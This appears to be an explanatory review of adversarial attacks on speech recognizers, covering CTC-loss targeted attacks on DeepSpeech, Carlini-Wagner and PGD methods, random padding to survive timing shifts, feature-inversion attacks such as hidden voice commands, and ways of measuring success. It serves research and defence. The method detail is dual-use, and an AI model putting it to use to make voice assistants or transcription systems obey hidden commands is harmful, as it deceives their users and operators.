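# Why adversarial attacks on speech recognition are harder to study than attacks on image classifiers, and what remains unsolved

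## How speech recognition works and what an adversarial example is

Automatic speech recognition converts recorded speech into text. Voice assistants, meeting transcripts and systems that search intercepted telephone calls all depend on it. Almost all current recognizers use neural networks. A change to the input too slight for a person to notice can turn a neural network's correct output into a wrong one, a weakness researchers first described for images. An adversarial example is an input that someone has deliberately changed in this way.

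*Intriguing properties of neural networks* (Szegedy et al., 2013) reported the effect in image networks but could not easily explain it, since the same networks did well on new, ordinary pictures. In a standard illustration, reprinted in *Adversarial Robustness of Vision in Open Foundation Models* (2025), a classifier labels a photograph "panda" with 57.7% confidence. After a faint pattern of noise is added, the classifier labels it "gibbon" with 99.3% confidence, though a person still sees a panda. The added pattern is called the perturbation and is usually written δ. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) describes such perturbations as "small but intentionally worst-case", which distinguishes them from random noise of the same strength.

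Speech recognizers are also vulnerable to adversarial examples, but how much of the image research applies to them is less settled. Abdullah, Warren and colleagues (2020) concluded in *SoK*, a survey of attacks on voice systems, that both attacks and defences differ substantially from those for image classifiers. Most of the reasons they gave concern how a recognizer works.

### From waveform to text

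Speech recognizers commonly measure the sound wave 16,000 times per second, so a recording of a five-second sentence is a list of 80,000 numbers, called samples. Some systems discard the stretches without speech and filter out high frequencies before processing the recording further.

The software can't identify a speech sound from a single sample, so it cuts the waveform into short overlapping frames, typically about 20 milliseconds long, during which the sound hardly changes. Whisper, the recognizer that OpenAI released in 2022, uses 25-millisecond frames and starts a new one every 10 milliseconds (Radford, Kim and colleagues, 2022, *Robust Speech Recognition via Large-Scale Weak Supervision*). Five seconds of speech therefore give about 500 frames.

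For each frame, a Fourier transform computes how strong each frequency is. A set of filters groups the frequencies along the Mel scale, which imitates human hearing by spending more detail on low frequencies than on high ones. A frequency of $f$ hertz sits on that scale at

$$m = 2595 \log_{10}(1 + f/700),$$

so that the first 1,000 hertz take up as much room as the next 2,400 or so. The software then takes logarithms, because perceived loudness grows much more slowly than physical intensity. Whisper stops here, with 80 numbers per frame. Many older recognizers apply one more transform and keep only the components that carry most of the information. Those are the Mel frequency cepstral coefficients, or MFCCs, which turn up throughout the early attack papers.

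Engineers wrote these steps by hand, and training does not adjust them. Abdullah and colleagues consider this a real difference from image classifiers, which almost always work on raw pixels. It also gives an attacker another weakness to exploit wherever the hand-written features and human hearing depend on different aspects of a sound.

The neural network then takes in the frames in order and outputs a probability distribution at each step. DeepSpeech, an early neural recognizer, is a simple example. *Audio Adversarial Examples* (Carlini and Wagner, 2018) describes Mozilla's version, which uses 50 frames per second of audio and, for each frame, outputs a probability for each of 28 symbols: the letters a to z, the space and a blank. For the five-second sentence, the output is a table with 250 columns and 28 rows.

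The decoder turns the table into text. A sound can last several frames, so the most likely symbols in successive frames might be "ll-oo-c-kk", where the hyphen is the blank. The decoder merges repeated symbols and then deletes the blanks, which leaves "lock". The blank also keeps double letters apart, so "aab--b" becomes "abb". Many frame-by-frame labellings reduce to the same text, and the probability of a text is the sum of their probabilities. Connectionist temporal classification (CTC) is the training loss that computes this sum. With CTC, nobody has to mark by hand where each letter falls in the recording.

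Finding the most probable text exactly is infeasible, since 28 symbols in 250 frames allow 28^250 labellings, a number with 362 digits. Greedy decoding takes the most likely symbol in each frame and reduces the resulting sequence. Beam search keeps several candidates at once and often uses a separate language model to favour plausible wording. An image classifier has no decoding stage because its answer is the label with the highest probability.

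### The recognizers in use

Until about 2010, recognizers modelled speech sounds with hidden Markov models, a statistical method. For some years afterwards, engineers combined these with neural networks. Later designs dropped the hidden Markov model and trained a single network to convert audio to text. Most of these have an encoder, which turns audio into a sequence of internal vectors, and a decoder, which turns the vectors into text.

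A CTC recognizer has a minimal decoder, a single layer that gives symbol probabilities for each frame, followed by the merging rule above. Transducers (RNN-T and its relatives) also feed earlier output back in, so each new symbol depends on the text so far.

Encoder-decoder models go further and drop the frame-by-frame output. Whisper belongs here. Its decoder writes word pieces, which are fragments of words, one after another. *Improving Rare-Word Recognition of Whisper in Zero-Shot Settings* (2025) puts the step in one line,

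$$p_i = P(y_i \mid y_{<i}, h, c),$$

where $y_{<i}$ is everything written so far, $h$ the encoded audio and $c$ a few control symbols that fix the language and the task. One wrong word piece can therefore affect every later one. OpenAI trained Whisper on 680,000 hours of audio with transcripts from the internet, and *Automatic Speech Recognition in the Modern Era* (2025), a review, credits that variety for its tolerance of background noise and accents.

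wav2vec 2.0 is an encoder that takes the raw waveform and learns its own features. Baevski, Zhou and colleagues (2020), in *wav2vec 2.0*, trained it first on speech without transcripts and then fine-tuned it on a small transcribed set. A common arrangement, which *A context-aware knowledge transferring strategy for CTC-based ASR* (2022) lays out, puts a CTC layer on top. Meta's *Omnilingual ASR* (2025), for more than 1,600 languages, comes in one version with a CTC layer and another with a Transformer decoder, both on wav2vec 2.0 encoders. (A Transformer is the network type behind most current language models.) For wav2vec 2.0 the point about hand-written features no longer holds.

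In March 2026, the open-source entries in *Open ASR Leaderboard* (Srivastav, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) included 32 with a Transformer decoder, 26 with CTC, 12 with a large language model as decoder and 8 transducers, with hybrids counted twice. The most accurate entries pair a Transformer or language-model decoder with a Conformer encoder, which mixes Transformer layers with convolutions. CTC remains in use because it is fast. NVIDIA's Parakeet CTC 1.1B makes about as many word errors as Whisper Large v3 but transcribes nearly 19 times as quickly. The recurrent CTC network that Carlini and Wagner attacked in 2018 is therefore related to some current systems, but it represents the whole field poorly.

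### The general form of an attack

Let $x$ be the original recording, $f$ the recognizer and $t$ the text that the attacker wants. The attacker looks for a perturbation δ that solves

$$\min_{\delta}\; \ell(f(x+\delta),\, t) + c\,\lVert\delta\rVert.$$

The loss ℓ measures how far the output is from $t$, so reducing it pushes the recognizer towards the chosen text. The second term penalizes large perturbations, and the constant $c$ sets the weight of that penalty. If the penalty is too strong, δ stays too small to change the transcript; if it is too weak, the attack succeeds but adds audible noise. The formula is the same for images, with pixels in place of audio samples and a class label in place of the text $t$.

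This is a targeted attack, since the attacker chose the output. In an untargeted attack, any wrong output will do, so the attacker replaces $t$ with the correct text and flips the sign of the loss to drive the output away from that text. Abdullah and colleagues give the example of a recording of the word "lock". An untargeted attack succeeds if the recognizer transcribes it as anything else, while a targeted attack might require "open".

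Targeted and untargeted attacks both matter for image classifiers, because even an untargeted attack makes the classifier's answer wrong. For speech, Carlini and Wagner regard untargeted attacks as mostly uninteresting, since changing "test sentence" to "test sentense" gains an attacker little. That seems right for a single misspelling, but an untargeted attack that garbles a whole sentence could help someone avoid automatic transcription.

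### What the attacker knows

An attacker with white-box access knows the whole system, including its parameters, and can compute exactly how each audio sample influences the loss. An attacker with black-box access can only submit audio and observe the output. Abdullah and colleagues give Siri, Alexa and Google's speech interface as examples of black-box systems. The type of output matters a good deal because some systems return probabilities, which show whether a small change helped, while others return only the finished text. Queries also cost money, and sending many of them may alert the operator.

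The survey adds two more levels of access. A grey-box attacker knows some components of the system, and a no-box attacker cannot even send queries, like a caller who suspects that someone is transcribing the call but has no access to the transcribing system. An attacker without white-box access can build the adversarial example on a different model and hope that it also works on the intended one, which researchers call transfer.

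In 2020 Abdullah and colleagues called white-box attacks impractical against real products because companies keep those systems secret. That is less true now. OpenAI published Whisper's parameters, and 74 of the 86 systems that Srivastav and colleagues compare are open-source. Anyone can run a white-box attack on these models, or on a product that uses one unchanged.

Attacks also differ in how the audio reaches the recognizer, which matters because the route can change the sound. An over-the-line attack delivers a digital file directly, with every sample intact. An over-the-air attack plays the sound through a loudspeaker, and a microphone picks it up along with the room's noise and echo.

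### Two standard attacks

Projected gradient descent, or PGD, starts from a fixed limit on the perturbation. For images the limit is usually that no pixel value may change by more than some small amount ε. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, made it the standard test. It runs as follows:

1. Start from a random point within the limit around the original image.
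2. Compute the gradient of the loss, which shows for each pixel whether raising or lowering it would increase the error.
3. Move every pixel by a small step α in the harmful direction.
4. Pull any pixel that has strayed beyond ε back to the limit, and repeat from step 2.

In symbols,

$$x^{k+1} = \Pi_{x+S}\big(x^k + \alpha\,\mathrm{sgn}(\nabla_x L(\theta, x^k, y))\big),$$

where $S$ is the set of allowed perturbations, Π the pulling back, θ the model's parameters and $y$ the correct label. A targeted version puts in the target label and steps downhill instead. The older fast gradient sign method takes one large step and stops.

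PGD can get stuck at a local maximum of the loss. To check how much this matters, Mądry and colleagues restarted it 100,000 times around each of several test images and found that the final losses were tightly clustered. They conjectured that no attack relying on gradients alone would do much better. This is a large part of why image researchers came to trust PGD as a standard test of robustness. The experiments covered only two sets of small images, so they don't show whether the same holds for speech.

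The Carlini-Wagner attack asks for the smallest perturbation that works. Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, minimize

$$\lVert\delta\rVert_2^2 + c \cdot g(x+\delta), \qquad g(x') = \max\Big(\max_{i \neq t} Z(x')_i - Z(x')_t,\; -\kappa\Big).$$

$Z$ stands for the scores that the network assigns to the classes before it converts them into probabilities. When κ is zero, $g$ falls to zero once the target class has the top score, and after that only the size of δ matters. With a larger κ, the network must make the error with more confidence. The constant $c$ now multiplies the attack term, so a larger value gives success more weight relative to keeping δ small, whereas in the general formula above it does the reverse. A change of variables keeps every pixel within its valid range. Adam, a standard optimizer, minimizes the objective, and a binary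 search looks for the smallest $c$ that still succeeds. To compare loss functions, they tried 20 values of $c$ and ran 10,000 steps for each.

A defence called defensive distillation had cut the success rate of earlier attacks from 95% to 0.5%, but Carlini and Wagner's new attacks succeeded against it every time. Their best loss function needed perturbations only about a third the size of those from the worst, so a vulnerable model can look safe if it is only tested with a weak attack.

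### The image experiment, and what changes with speech

A typical image experiment is simple to run and interpret. Mądry and colleagues used CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs of the same size, each belonging to exactly one of ten classes. The attacker may change each colour value, on a scale from 0 to 255, by at most 8. The researcher counts how many images still get the right label. A network they had trained on PGD attacks to make it more resistant labelled 87.3% of unaltered images correctly, compared with 56.1% under the one-step attack, 50.0% under seven steps of PGD and 45.8% under twenty. Anyone with the same images, limit and attack can repeat the measurement and compare results.

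The limit on pixel change is a convention, and Carlini and Wagner, who use it, say that no distance measure captures human perception perfectly. Results in image research are easier to compare partly because researchers agreed to use the same imperfect measures.

The five-second sentence has 80,000 samples, or 250 frames of 20 milliseconds if the frames do not overlap. That is less than a third of the 268,203 values in a photograph for Inception v3, the larger network in Carlini and Wagner's experiments, which takes images of 299 by 299 pixels in three colours. Attacking speech is hard despite the smaller input because the next sentence may last two seconds or twelve, the transcript can also vary in length, and the attacker has to steer the whole transcript at once. Success is also hard to measure, because a transcript can be partly wrong, and it is not obvious whether changing three words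 out of twelve is enough.

Some speech experiments avoid all of this. In *Did you hear that?*, Alzantot, Balaji and Srivastava (2018) attacked a small network that sorts one-second clips into single commands such as "yes", "no" and "stop". Because the clips have a fixed length and the labels come from a fixed list, the experiment closely resembles one on images. They had black-box access with probabilities and used a genetic algorithm, which adds random noise to many copies of a clip, keeps the copies that raise the target's probability, mixes them and repeats. The attack produced the chosen label in 87% of cases, and 23 listeners gave the original word for 89% of the 1,500 altered clips they labelled. This is weak evidence about how attacks would perform on full sentences.

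### First attacks on speech, 2016 to 2018

The first well-known attacks on voice systems were not adversarial examples in the strict sense, because they created new sounds instead of altering an existing recording so that it still sounds unchanged. In 2016 Carlini and others built "hidden voice commands", noises that a phone accepts as speech but a person cannot understand. A year later, DolphinAttack sent commands as ultrasound, which microphones pick up but people do not hear.

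Attacks that did so followed in 2017. Gong and Poellabauer perturbed raw waveforms directly. Zhan, Tan and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Example Attacks against ASR Systems*, list this as the first attack on an end-to-end recognizer, but the original paper's title refers to paralinguistics, which concerns how something is said rather than which words are used. Cisse and colleagues introduced another method, Houdini, the same year. Zhan and colleagues call it untargeted, whereas Carlini and Wagner say it could produce chosen phrases if they sounded similar to the original. Cisse and colleagues found targeted attacks "much more challenging when dealing with speech recognition systems" than with vision.

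In 2018, CommanderSong, by Yuan and colleagues, hid commands in songs to attack a recognizer of the older hybrid type. The same year, Carlini and Wagner removed the restriction to similar phrases. They took 100 recordings from the Mozilla Common Voice collection, picked ten wrong transcripts for each at random, and made DeepSpeech produce the chosen text exactly in every case. On average, the perturbation's peak was 31 decibels below the peak of the speech, or about one thirty-fifth of its amplitude. Alzantot and colleagues had used a genetic algorithm because they saw no efficient way to compute gradients through the MFCC step, but Carlini and Wagner computed those gradients directly.

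The attack needed white-box access and roughly an hour of computing per example on one graphics card, and the audio had to be fed directly to the system rather than played through a speaker. Carlini and Wagner acknowledged these limits and ended their paper with four open questions.

Carlini and Wagner's work left four questions open. The first was whether such attacks can survive playback through the air. Theirs did not, although hidden voice commands and DolphinAttack did, and image attacks already worked in the physical world. The second was whether universal perturbations exist for audio, meaning a single sound that would turn any recording into the target phrase. Image researchers had found one pattern that makes classifiers mislabel arbitrary pictures. The third was whether audio adversarial examples transfer between recognizers, as image examples often do between classifiers. The fourth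 was which defences work on audio. As far as Carlini and Wagner knew, everyone who had proposed a defence had tested it only on images.

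## Computing a perturbation that changes a whole transcript

The general formula for an attack is the same for speech and images, but Abdullah and colleagues argued in 2020 that four things make it hard to run an image attack on audio samples instead of pixels: the hand-written processing in front of the network, the sequential design of the network, the discrete nature of language, and older statistical components such as hidden Markov models. They were describing the typical recognizer of that time, and recognizers have changed a good deal since. Even in 2020, some of these reasons were weaker than they looked.

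### How the four reasons have held up

A gradient-based attack has to carry gradients back from the network's output to the audio samples, through the logarithm, the Mel filters and the Fourier transform. Each of these steps is differentiable, so Carlini and Wagner could compute gradients through all of them. The front end has also become simpler. In *A Modularized Approach to Study the Security of Automatic Speech Recognition Systems*, a second survey of the field, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2021) explain that the last transform in the MFCC step removes correlations between the features. Older statistical models needed this but neural networks don't, so plain filter-bank features are replacing MFCCs. wav2vec 2.0 doesn't use hand-written features at all. Preprocessing therefore gives little protection against gradient-based attacks, and it opens another line of attack, covered at the end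 of this section.

The argument about sequences concerns recurrent networks, which pass an internal state from each frame to the next. The gradient that links a late output to an early sample is a product of many factors, one for each step in between, and such products tend to shrink towards zero or grow very large. Abdullah and colleagues concluded that this makes adversarial examples harder to find. A Transformer connects every frame directly to every other, so the gradient has a much shorter path. But the best evidence against the argument came before the switch to Transformers, when Carlini and Wagner reached all their targets on a recurrent network.

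Removing both the recurrence and the hand-written features does not seem to help the defender either. In *Watch What You Pretrain For*, Olivier, Abdullah and Raj (2022) attacked seven versions of wav2vec 2.0, which takes raw audio as input and uses a Transformer and CTC. After 1,000 steps with white-box access, the output matched the chosen text in 96% to 99.9% of characters for six versions and 67% for the seventh.

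The fast gradient sign method, a single-step attack, often works on images because the loss changes almost linearly near the original picture. When Carlini and Wagner tried the same kind of step on DeepSpeech, the loss at first fell faster than it did along the direction of a known adversarial example, but then levelled off well short of the target. They attribute this to the MFCC step and the many rounds of recurrence. One step was still enough to produce a wrong transcript, though not the target one. *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses for Speech Recognition Systems* (2021) similarly notes that a targeted attack can miss its phrase and still badly damage the output.

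Choosing a word or letter is a discrete step with no useful gradient. Image classifiers also make discrete choices, such as between "panda" and "gibbon", and in both cases the attacker works with the probabilities behind the choice. But a speech recognizer also has to search for its answer, and beam search discards candidates along the way. Abdullah and colleagues point out that the attacker must then find a differentiable substitute for the search or use much more computation, and may still not get the desired text. Of their objections to gradient attacks, this one has held up best, because current recognizers still search.

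For encoder-decoder models, the usual substitute is the cross-entropy loss from training. *Imperceptible, Robust, and Targeted Adversarial Examples for Automatic Speech Recognition* (Qin, Carlini and colleagues, 2019) attacked a model of this type called Lingvo. The loss measures the probability of each word piece in the target, given the target text before it, and adds up the results. It doesn't include the search. At run time, however, the decoder continues from its own output, so one wrong word piece can cause errors in the rest of the transcript.

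For hidden Markov models, the last item on the list, Abdullah and colleagues expected that attackers would have to adapt gradient methods to expectation-maximization, the procedure used to fit these models. *Robustifying automatic speech recognition by extracting slowly varying features* (2021) uses an easier method. A forced aligner (software that matches a given text to a recording in time) first fixes the state that the model should be in at each frame, and PGD then pushes the output towards that sequence. The test was not demanding, because the targets were strings of one to five digits. This limitation hardly matters now, because few new recognizers contain a hidden Markov model.

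### Attacking through CTC

To attack DeepSpeech, Carlini and Wagner needed to measure how far its whole table of symbol probabilities was from the target text. They used the CTC loss, which DeepSpeech was trained with.

A very small case shows how it works. Suppose a recording has three frames, the only symbols are *a*, *b* and the blank (written as a hyphen), and the attacker wants the text "ab". Suppose also that the network currently gives these probabilities, invented for the example:

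| Symbol | Frame 1 | Frame 2 | Frame 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | 0.70 | 0.20 | 0.45 |
| b | 0.10 | 0.35 | 0.40 |
| blank | 0.20 | 0.45 | 0.15 |

Five labellings reduce to "ab". Researchers call them the alignments of "ab". The probability of an alignment is the product of its three entries in the table:

- aab: 0.70 × 0.20 × 0.40 = 0.056
- abb: 0.70 × 0.35 × 0.40 = 0.098
- -ab: 0.20 × 0.20 × 0.40 = 0.016
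- a-b: 0.70 × 0.45 × 0.40 = 0.126
- ab-: 0.70 × 0.35 × 0.15 = 0.037

Together they give "ab" a probability of 0.333. The CTC loss is the negative logarithm of that sum,

$$\text{CTC-Loss}(f(x), t) = -\log \sum_{\pi \in \Pi(t)} \prod_i f(x)^i_{\pi_i},$$

which comes to 1.10 here. $\Pi(t)$ is the set of alignments of the target $t$, and $f(x)^i_{\pi_i}$ is the probability that frame $i$ gives to the symbol which alignment π puts there. The attacker can lower the loss by making any of the five alignments more likely, and the gradient gives most weight to those that are already likely. So the attacker never has to decide where in the recording each letter should fall.

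With real recordings, the sum has too many terms to add one by one. A target of 50 letters with no double letters has about 4 × 10^81 alignments over the 250 frames of a five-second sentence. Dynamic programming avoids listing them by moving through the frames in order and storing, for each position in the target, the total probability of all partial alignments that have reached it.

The attack itself then minimizes

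$$\lVert\delta\rVert_2^2 + c \cdot \text{CTC-Loss}(x+\delta,\, t) \quad \text{such that} \quad \mathrm{dB}_x(\delta) \le \tau,$$

where $\mathrm{dB}_x(\delta)$ is the peak of the perturbation relative to the peak of the recording. The cap τ starts out loose. Each time the attack succeeds, Carlini and Wagner lower the cap and continue from where they were, until they can find no further solution. They penalize the sum of squares because minimizing the peak directly tends to make the optimization oscillate around a solution without settling. Adam runs for up to 5,000 steps and changes the entire recording at once, whereas the people behind the hidden voice commands of 2016 had built their sounds one frame at a time.

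An attack can succeed without bringing the CTC loss near zero. In the one example whose loss is plotted, the target phrase appeared once the loss fell below 10. If the logarithm is natural, a loss of 10 means a probability of about 1 in 22,000 for the whole phrase. The target can still be the most likely text because the remaining probability is spread over a vast number of other texts. In a ten-class image classifier, the most likely label always has a probability of at least 10%.

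Each extra character in the target transcript requires a perturbation about 0.1 decibels louder, while a longer original recording makes the attack easier. Carlini and Wagner think the two effects roughly cancel but could not confirm it statistically. Silence was the easiest target they tried. With a perturbation more than 45 decibels below the speech, they could make any phrase disappear from the transcript. This partly explains why longer recordings are easier to attack, since the attacker can silence the sounds that don't fit the target and keep the ones that do. With a short recording, the attacker has to create the missing sounds. Starting from music was harder than starting from speech, and took 20,000 steps and a perturbation averaging −20 decibels.

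The number of frames also sets a hard limit on the target. "Abb" needs at least four frames because a blank must separate the two b's, and DeepSpeech can write at most 50 characters per second. Carlini and Wagner reached that maximum with a perturbation at −18 decibels. *Language Dependencies in Adversarial Attacks on Speech Recognition Systems* (2022) tested target length in English and German with Qin and colleagues' method. Every attack succeeded when the target's length was within 10% of the original's. When targets were 50% longer, the attack failed on one sentence in each language, for a success rate of 97.5%. This suggests that length matters little within ordinary bounds, though the test used only about 40 sentences per language, judging by the percentages.

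### Greedy decoding, beam search and a better loss

Minimizing the CTC loss wastes part of an attacker's perturbation on letters that already match the target. If the target is "ABCD" and the recognizer already outputs "ABCX", only the last letter needs to change, but minimizing the loss also makes the A more A-like, the B more B-like, and so on.

Carlini and Wagner therefore designed a loss that drops to zero for any frame that is already right. For a frame with probabilities $y$ and the desired symbol $t$, it is

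$$\ell(y,t) = \max\Big(\max_{t' \neq t} y_{t'} - y_t,\; 0\Big).$$

(Their paper prints the two terms in the opposite order, which contradicts its own explanation.) This is close to the function $g$ in their image attack, applied once per frame. But there is a complication that images don't have. The loss needs to know which symbol each frame should give, and a text has too many alignments to try them all. So the attack has two stages:

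1. Find an adversarial example with the CTC loss and read off the most likely symbol in each frame. These symbols form an alignment of the target.
2. Keep that alignment fixed and, starting from the first perturbation, look for a quieter one with the new loss.

Each frame also gets its own constant $c_i$ because some characters are harder to produce than others. A single constant would have to be large enough for the hardest character, which would make it too large for the rest.

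The average perturbation fell from −31 to −38 decibels, or to less than half its earlier amplitude. This was a smaller improvement than the choice of loss had produced on images.

The quieter attack is certain to work only against greedy decoding, as the small table above shows. Suppose the attacker wants "aa" instead of "ab". The most likely symbols in the three frames are *a*, blank and *a*, so greedy decoding outputs "aa", the new loss is zero in every frame, and the attack stops. But a-a is the only alignment of "aa" that fits into three frames, and its probability is 0.142, while the probabilities of the five alignments of "ab" add up to 0.333. A beam search that adds up the probabilities of alignments would output "ab", and the attack would fail.

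An attacker who wanted "ab" would have the opposite problem, because a greedy decoder still outputs "aa" even though "ab" is already the most probable text under the CTC loss.

Carlini and Wagner report that, under beam search, the output of their quieter examples is often closer to the target than to the original but not an exact match. They don't report how often these mismatches occur or how large they are. An attacker could probably restore many of the exact matches by requiring a margin in each frame, as κ does in Carlini and Wagner's image attack, and accepting a louder perturbation. A success rate for speech means little unless the researcher also reports which decoder was used, a setting that image experiments don't have.

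### Shifting the audio by a few milliseconds

Many adversarial examples for speech stop working if someone adds a little silence at the beginning. In *Towards Resistant Audio Adversarial Examples*, Dörr, Markert and colleagues (2020) made four examples with Carlini and Wagner's method and added between 0 and 800 zero samples (less than 0.05 seconds of silence) to the start of each. DeepSpeech transcribed the targets perfectly without the added silence, but with it the transcript could differ from the target by up to 30 character edits, for targets of only 22 to 51 characters.

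The pattern of failures indicates that the perturbation was fitted to one particular division of the audio into frames. DeepSpeech uses 50 frames per second, so it starts a new frame every 320 samples. A shift of 320 or 640 samples produces the same division, and the attack works again. Shifts that aren't multiples of 320 put different samples into each frame. When Dörr and colleagues shifted one recording by 160 samples, the MFCCs of the adversarial version changed more than those of the original. On Lingvo, which starts a new frame every 512 samples, the errors repeated at that interval.

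Among the examples that Qin and colleagues had published for Lingvo, those optimized mainly to survive simulated room echo stayed fairly close to their targets at every shift, but those that also had to be inaudible were more sensitive to the shifts.

There is a simple remedy. At each step of the optimization, Dörr and colleagues put a random amount of silence before the recording and the rest of a 320-sample allowance after it. They computed the gradient, discarded the part that fell on the silence and updated the perturbation. After $N$ steps the expected number of different shifts covered is

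$$320\left(1 - \left(\tfrac{319}{320}\right)^N\right),$$

or 306 of the 320 after 1,000 steps. Three of the four new examples then gave the exact target at every shift they tried, and the fourth was at worst one character off.

The test covered only four examples on one recognizer, but its result suggests that frame sensitivity is more a flaw in the attack method than a strength of the recognizer. Dörr and colleagues compare it to rotating an image slightly, which can also change a classifier's answer. The problem is more troublesome with audio because timing shifts are unavoidable outside a digital file. Moving a microphone 2.1 centimetres further away delays the sound by one sample. A defence that happens to trim a few milliseconds will also look effective against any attack that lacks the random padding.

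### Texts that are easier to force

Recognizers also know something about which texts are likely, and this affects how hard it is to force a given target. Where a separate language model assists the beam search, the decoder typically ranks each candidate text $y$ by

$$\log P(y \mid x) + \lambda \log P_{\mathrm{LM}}(y).$$

The term $P(y \mid x)$ comes from the sound, $P_{\mathrm{LM}}(y)$ comes from the language model, and λ sets the language model's weight. In an encoder-decoder model, the decoder itself contains the same kind of knowledge about which texts are likely. An attacker who wants an unlikely text, such as a password or an unusual name, has to overcome the language model as well as the sound.

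It is less obvious whether the language model helps when the target is ordinary English, because the original sentence is usually ordinary English too. The language model therefore favours neither at the start of an attack. Once the perturbation has spoiled the evidence for the original, the target's main rivals are probably misspelled versions of it, and the language model would help the attacker by favouring the target over them.

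The nearest evidence comes from *Exploring Targeted Universal Adversarial Perturbations to End-to-end ASR Models* (Lu, Han and colleagues, 2021), which tested a decoder with built-in language knowledge. Lu, Han and colleagues looked for a single four-second clip that, played before any sentence, would make an encoder-decoder model write a chosen text. "Thank you" worked 99.9% of the time on their cleaner test set. "Carpe diem", also two words but much rarer in English, worked 95.7% of the time and needed a clip about 12 decibels louder. "To be or not to be" worked 67% of the time. Adding "that is the question" cut success to 1.6%, even though the longer line is just as familiar, and a full sentence about Sisyphus never worked.

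So rare words do seem to make an attack harder, but length matters far more. Lu and colleagues made no attempt to keep the clip quiet, and they noticed that it contained sounds similar to the target words, so the system may to some extent have been transcribing what was audible in the clip.

*Hearing the Unspoken* (Xie, Cullen and colleagues, 2026) instead uses a language model to help the attacker. The system transcribes the beginning of a sentence and uses Llama 3 8B to predict what the speaker will say next. A second network then generates noise from the audio and text for the following three seconds. With noise 20 decibels below the speech, this untargeted attack raised wav2vec 2.0's word error rate from 2.05% to 35.63%. The same network without any text raised it to 15.15%.

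The evidence that predicting language helps an attacker is weaker than that result suggests. The 35.63% figure is for noise that starts at once, but the system took about two thirds of a second on average to produce the noise. With a delay of half a second, the version without text did better, at 19.57% against 16.26%, while with a full second the version with text did better, at 18.89% against 14.52%. Xie and colleagues also replaced the guess with a transcript of what the speaker went on to say, and the result with no delay fell from 35.63% to 23.53%. They conclude that the advantage does not depend on the guess being right, and if so, it is unclear whether prediction is what helps.

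Their comparison with PGD also has a problem, because PGD most likely stopped too early. It had access to the whole recording and the correct transcript and had the same noise budget, so in principle it could have found any perturbation that their system found. It reached only 17.01%, but it ran for 40 steps, compared with the thousands in Carlini and Wagner's attack.

Results in the same paper hint that a prior can protect a recognizer. Noise made for wav2vec 2.0 hardly affected a small version of Whisper, whose error rate stayed within about 1.5 percentage points of normal. Xie and colleagues suggest that Whisper's decoder can use the surrounding words to override a damaged stretch of sound. They also name its larger training set and its different input features as possible causes, and the experiment can't separate the three. The noise also wasn't made for Whisper, and attacks often fail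 on models they weren't built for. To find out how much the decoder's prior contributes, someone would have to attack Whisper directly, using likely and unlikely target transcripts of the same length.

### Different sounds with nearly the same features

Everything so far has relied on gradients. Signal-processing attacks leave the network alone and exploit the hand-written features in front of it.

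Those features discard much of the information in the audio. Whisper's front end turns the 16,000 samples in a second of audio into 100 frames of 80 numbers, which is half as many values. Many different waveforms must therefore produce the same features. The front end keeps the strength of each frequency but discards its phase, the position of the wave in its cycle. Reversing the samples in a single frame leaves the strength of every frequency exactly the same. Because frames overlap, doing this throughout a recording preserves the features only approximately, but that may be enough for a recognizer.

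An attacker can exploit the mismatch with human hearing by changing what people hear while keeping the features nearly the same, so that a command sounds like noise but the recognizer still transcribes it. According to Chen and colleagues, "Hidden Voice Commands" did this by computing the MFCCs of a command and working backwards to a different sound with similar values. An attacker can also remove parts of the signal that the recognizer needs but people barely miss, as in the Kenansville attack, so that a sentence sounds normal but the transcript is wrong.

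According to Abdullah and colleagues, attacks of this kind need fewer than 15 queries and a few seconds of computing, with no access to the model's parameters. Their survey lists one that worked on 12 different speech and speaker recognition systems, which makes sense if those systems extracted similar features from the audio before passing them to very different networks. But these attacks give the attacker less control over the result. In 2020, making a recording that sounds clean and is transcribed as a chosen text still required optimization.

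Abdullah and colleagues described these attacks as so far unique to speech. The claim holds for a classifier that reads raw pixels, which has no fixed feature step to exploit. It needs qualifying for complete image systems, many of which shrink a picture before classifying it. An attacker can hide a second picture in the pixels that survive the shrinking, and Chen and colleagues suggest applying the same idea to audio.

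Wav2vec 2.0 has no Mel filters and no step that deliberately discards phase, so an attack built around those steps is not guaranteed to work on it. Its learned layers may still ignore differences that people hear, but an attacker would have to find those differences and might need gradients to do it.

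## Measuring success and audibility

A transcript can be partly wrong, so researchers have to decide how close an attack must come to its goal to count as a success. They also have to find out whether people would hear the perturbation, which has proved harder.

### Counting wrong words

The usual measure of a transcript is its word error rate, or WER:

$$\text{WER} = \frac{S + D + I}{N}$$

$N$ is the number of words in the reference, the transcript treated as correct. $S$ is the number of reference words the recognizer replaced, $D$ the number it left out, and $I$ the number of extra words it added. If the reference is "open the door" and the recognizer outputs "we sold seven old bicycles", there are three substitutions and two insertions, so the WER is (3 + 0 + 2)/3, or 167%.

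Word error rates (WERs) above 100% also occur in real experiments. In *Adversarial Attacks Against Automatic Speech Recognition Systems via Psychoacoustic Hiding*, Schönherr, Kohls and colleagues (2018) attacked Kaldi, a recognizer that combines a neural network with a hidden Markov model. When they allowed almost no audible noise, the WER against their target text reached 138%. They explain that the recognizer can transcribe the original sentence instead of the target or along with it, and the original may have more words.

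The sentence error rate, the share of transcripts with at least one mistake, is a far stricter measure than the WER. On 1,000 unaltered recordings, Qin and colleagues measured a WER of 4.47% for Lingvo, but it transcribed only 58.6% of the sentences perfectly, which is a sentence error rate of 41.4%. If any wrong transcript counted as a successful untargeted attack, about 41% of these unaltered recordings would count as successes. (The problem is smaller with images. The classifier that Mądry and colleagues trained mislabelled 12.7% of unaltered pictures.) For untargeted attacks, researchers therefore usually report how far the WER rises above its level on unaltered recordings.

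A high word error rate (WER) means success in an untargeted attack, where the output is compared with what the speaker really said, but failure in a targeted attack, where it is compared with the attacker's text. A WER of 90%, for example, would be an excellent result for an untargeted attack and a failure for a targeted one. The failed targeted attack may still have prevented the system from transcribing the original speech correctly, but a reader can only tell if the researcher reports WER against both texts.

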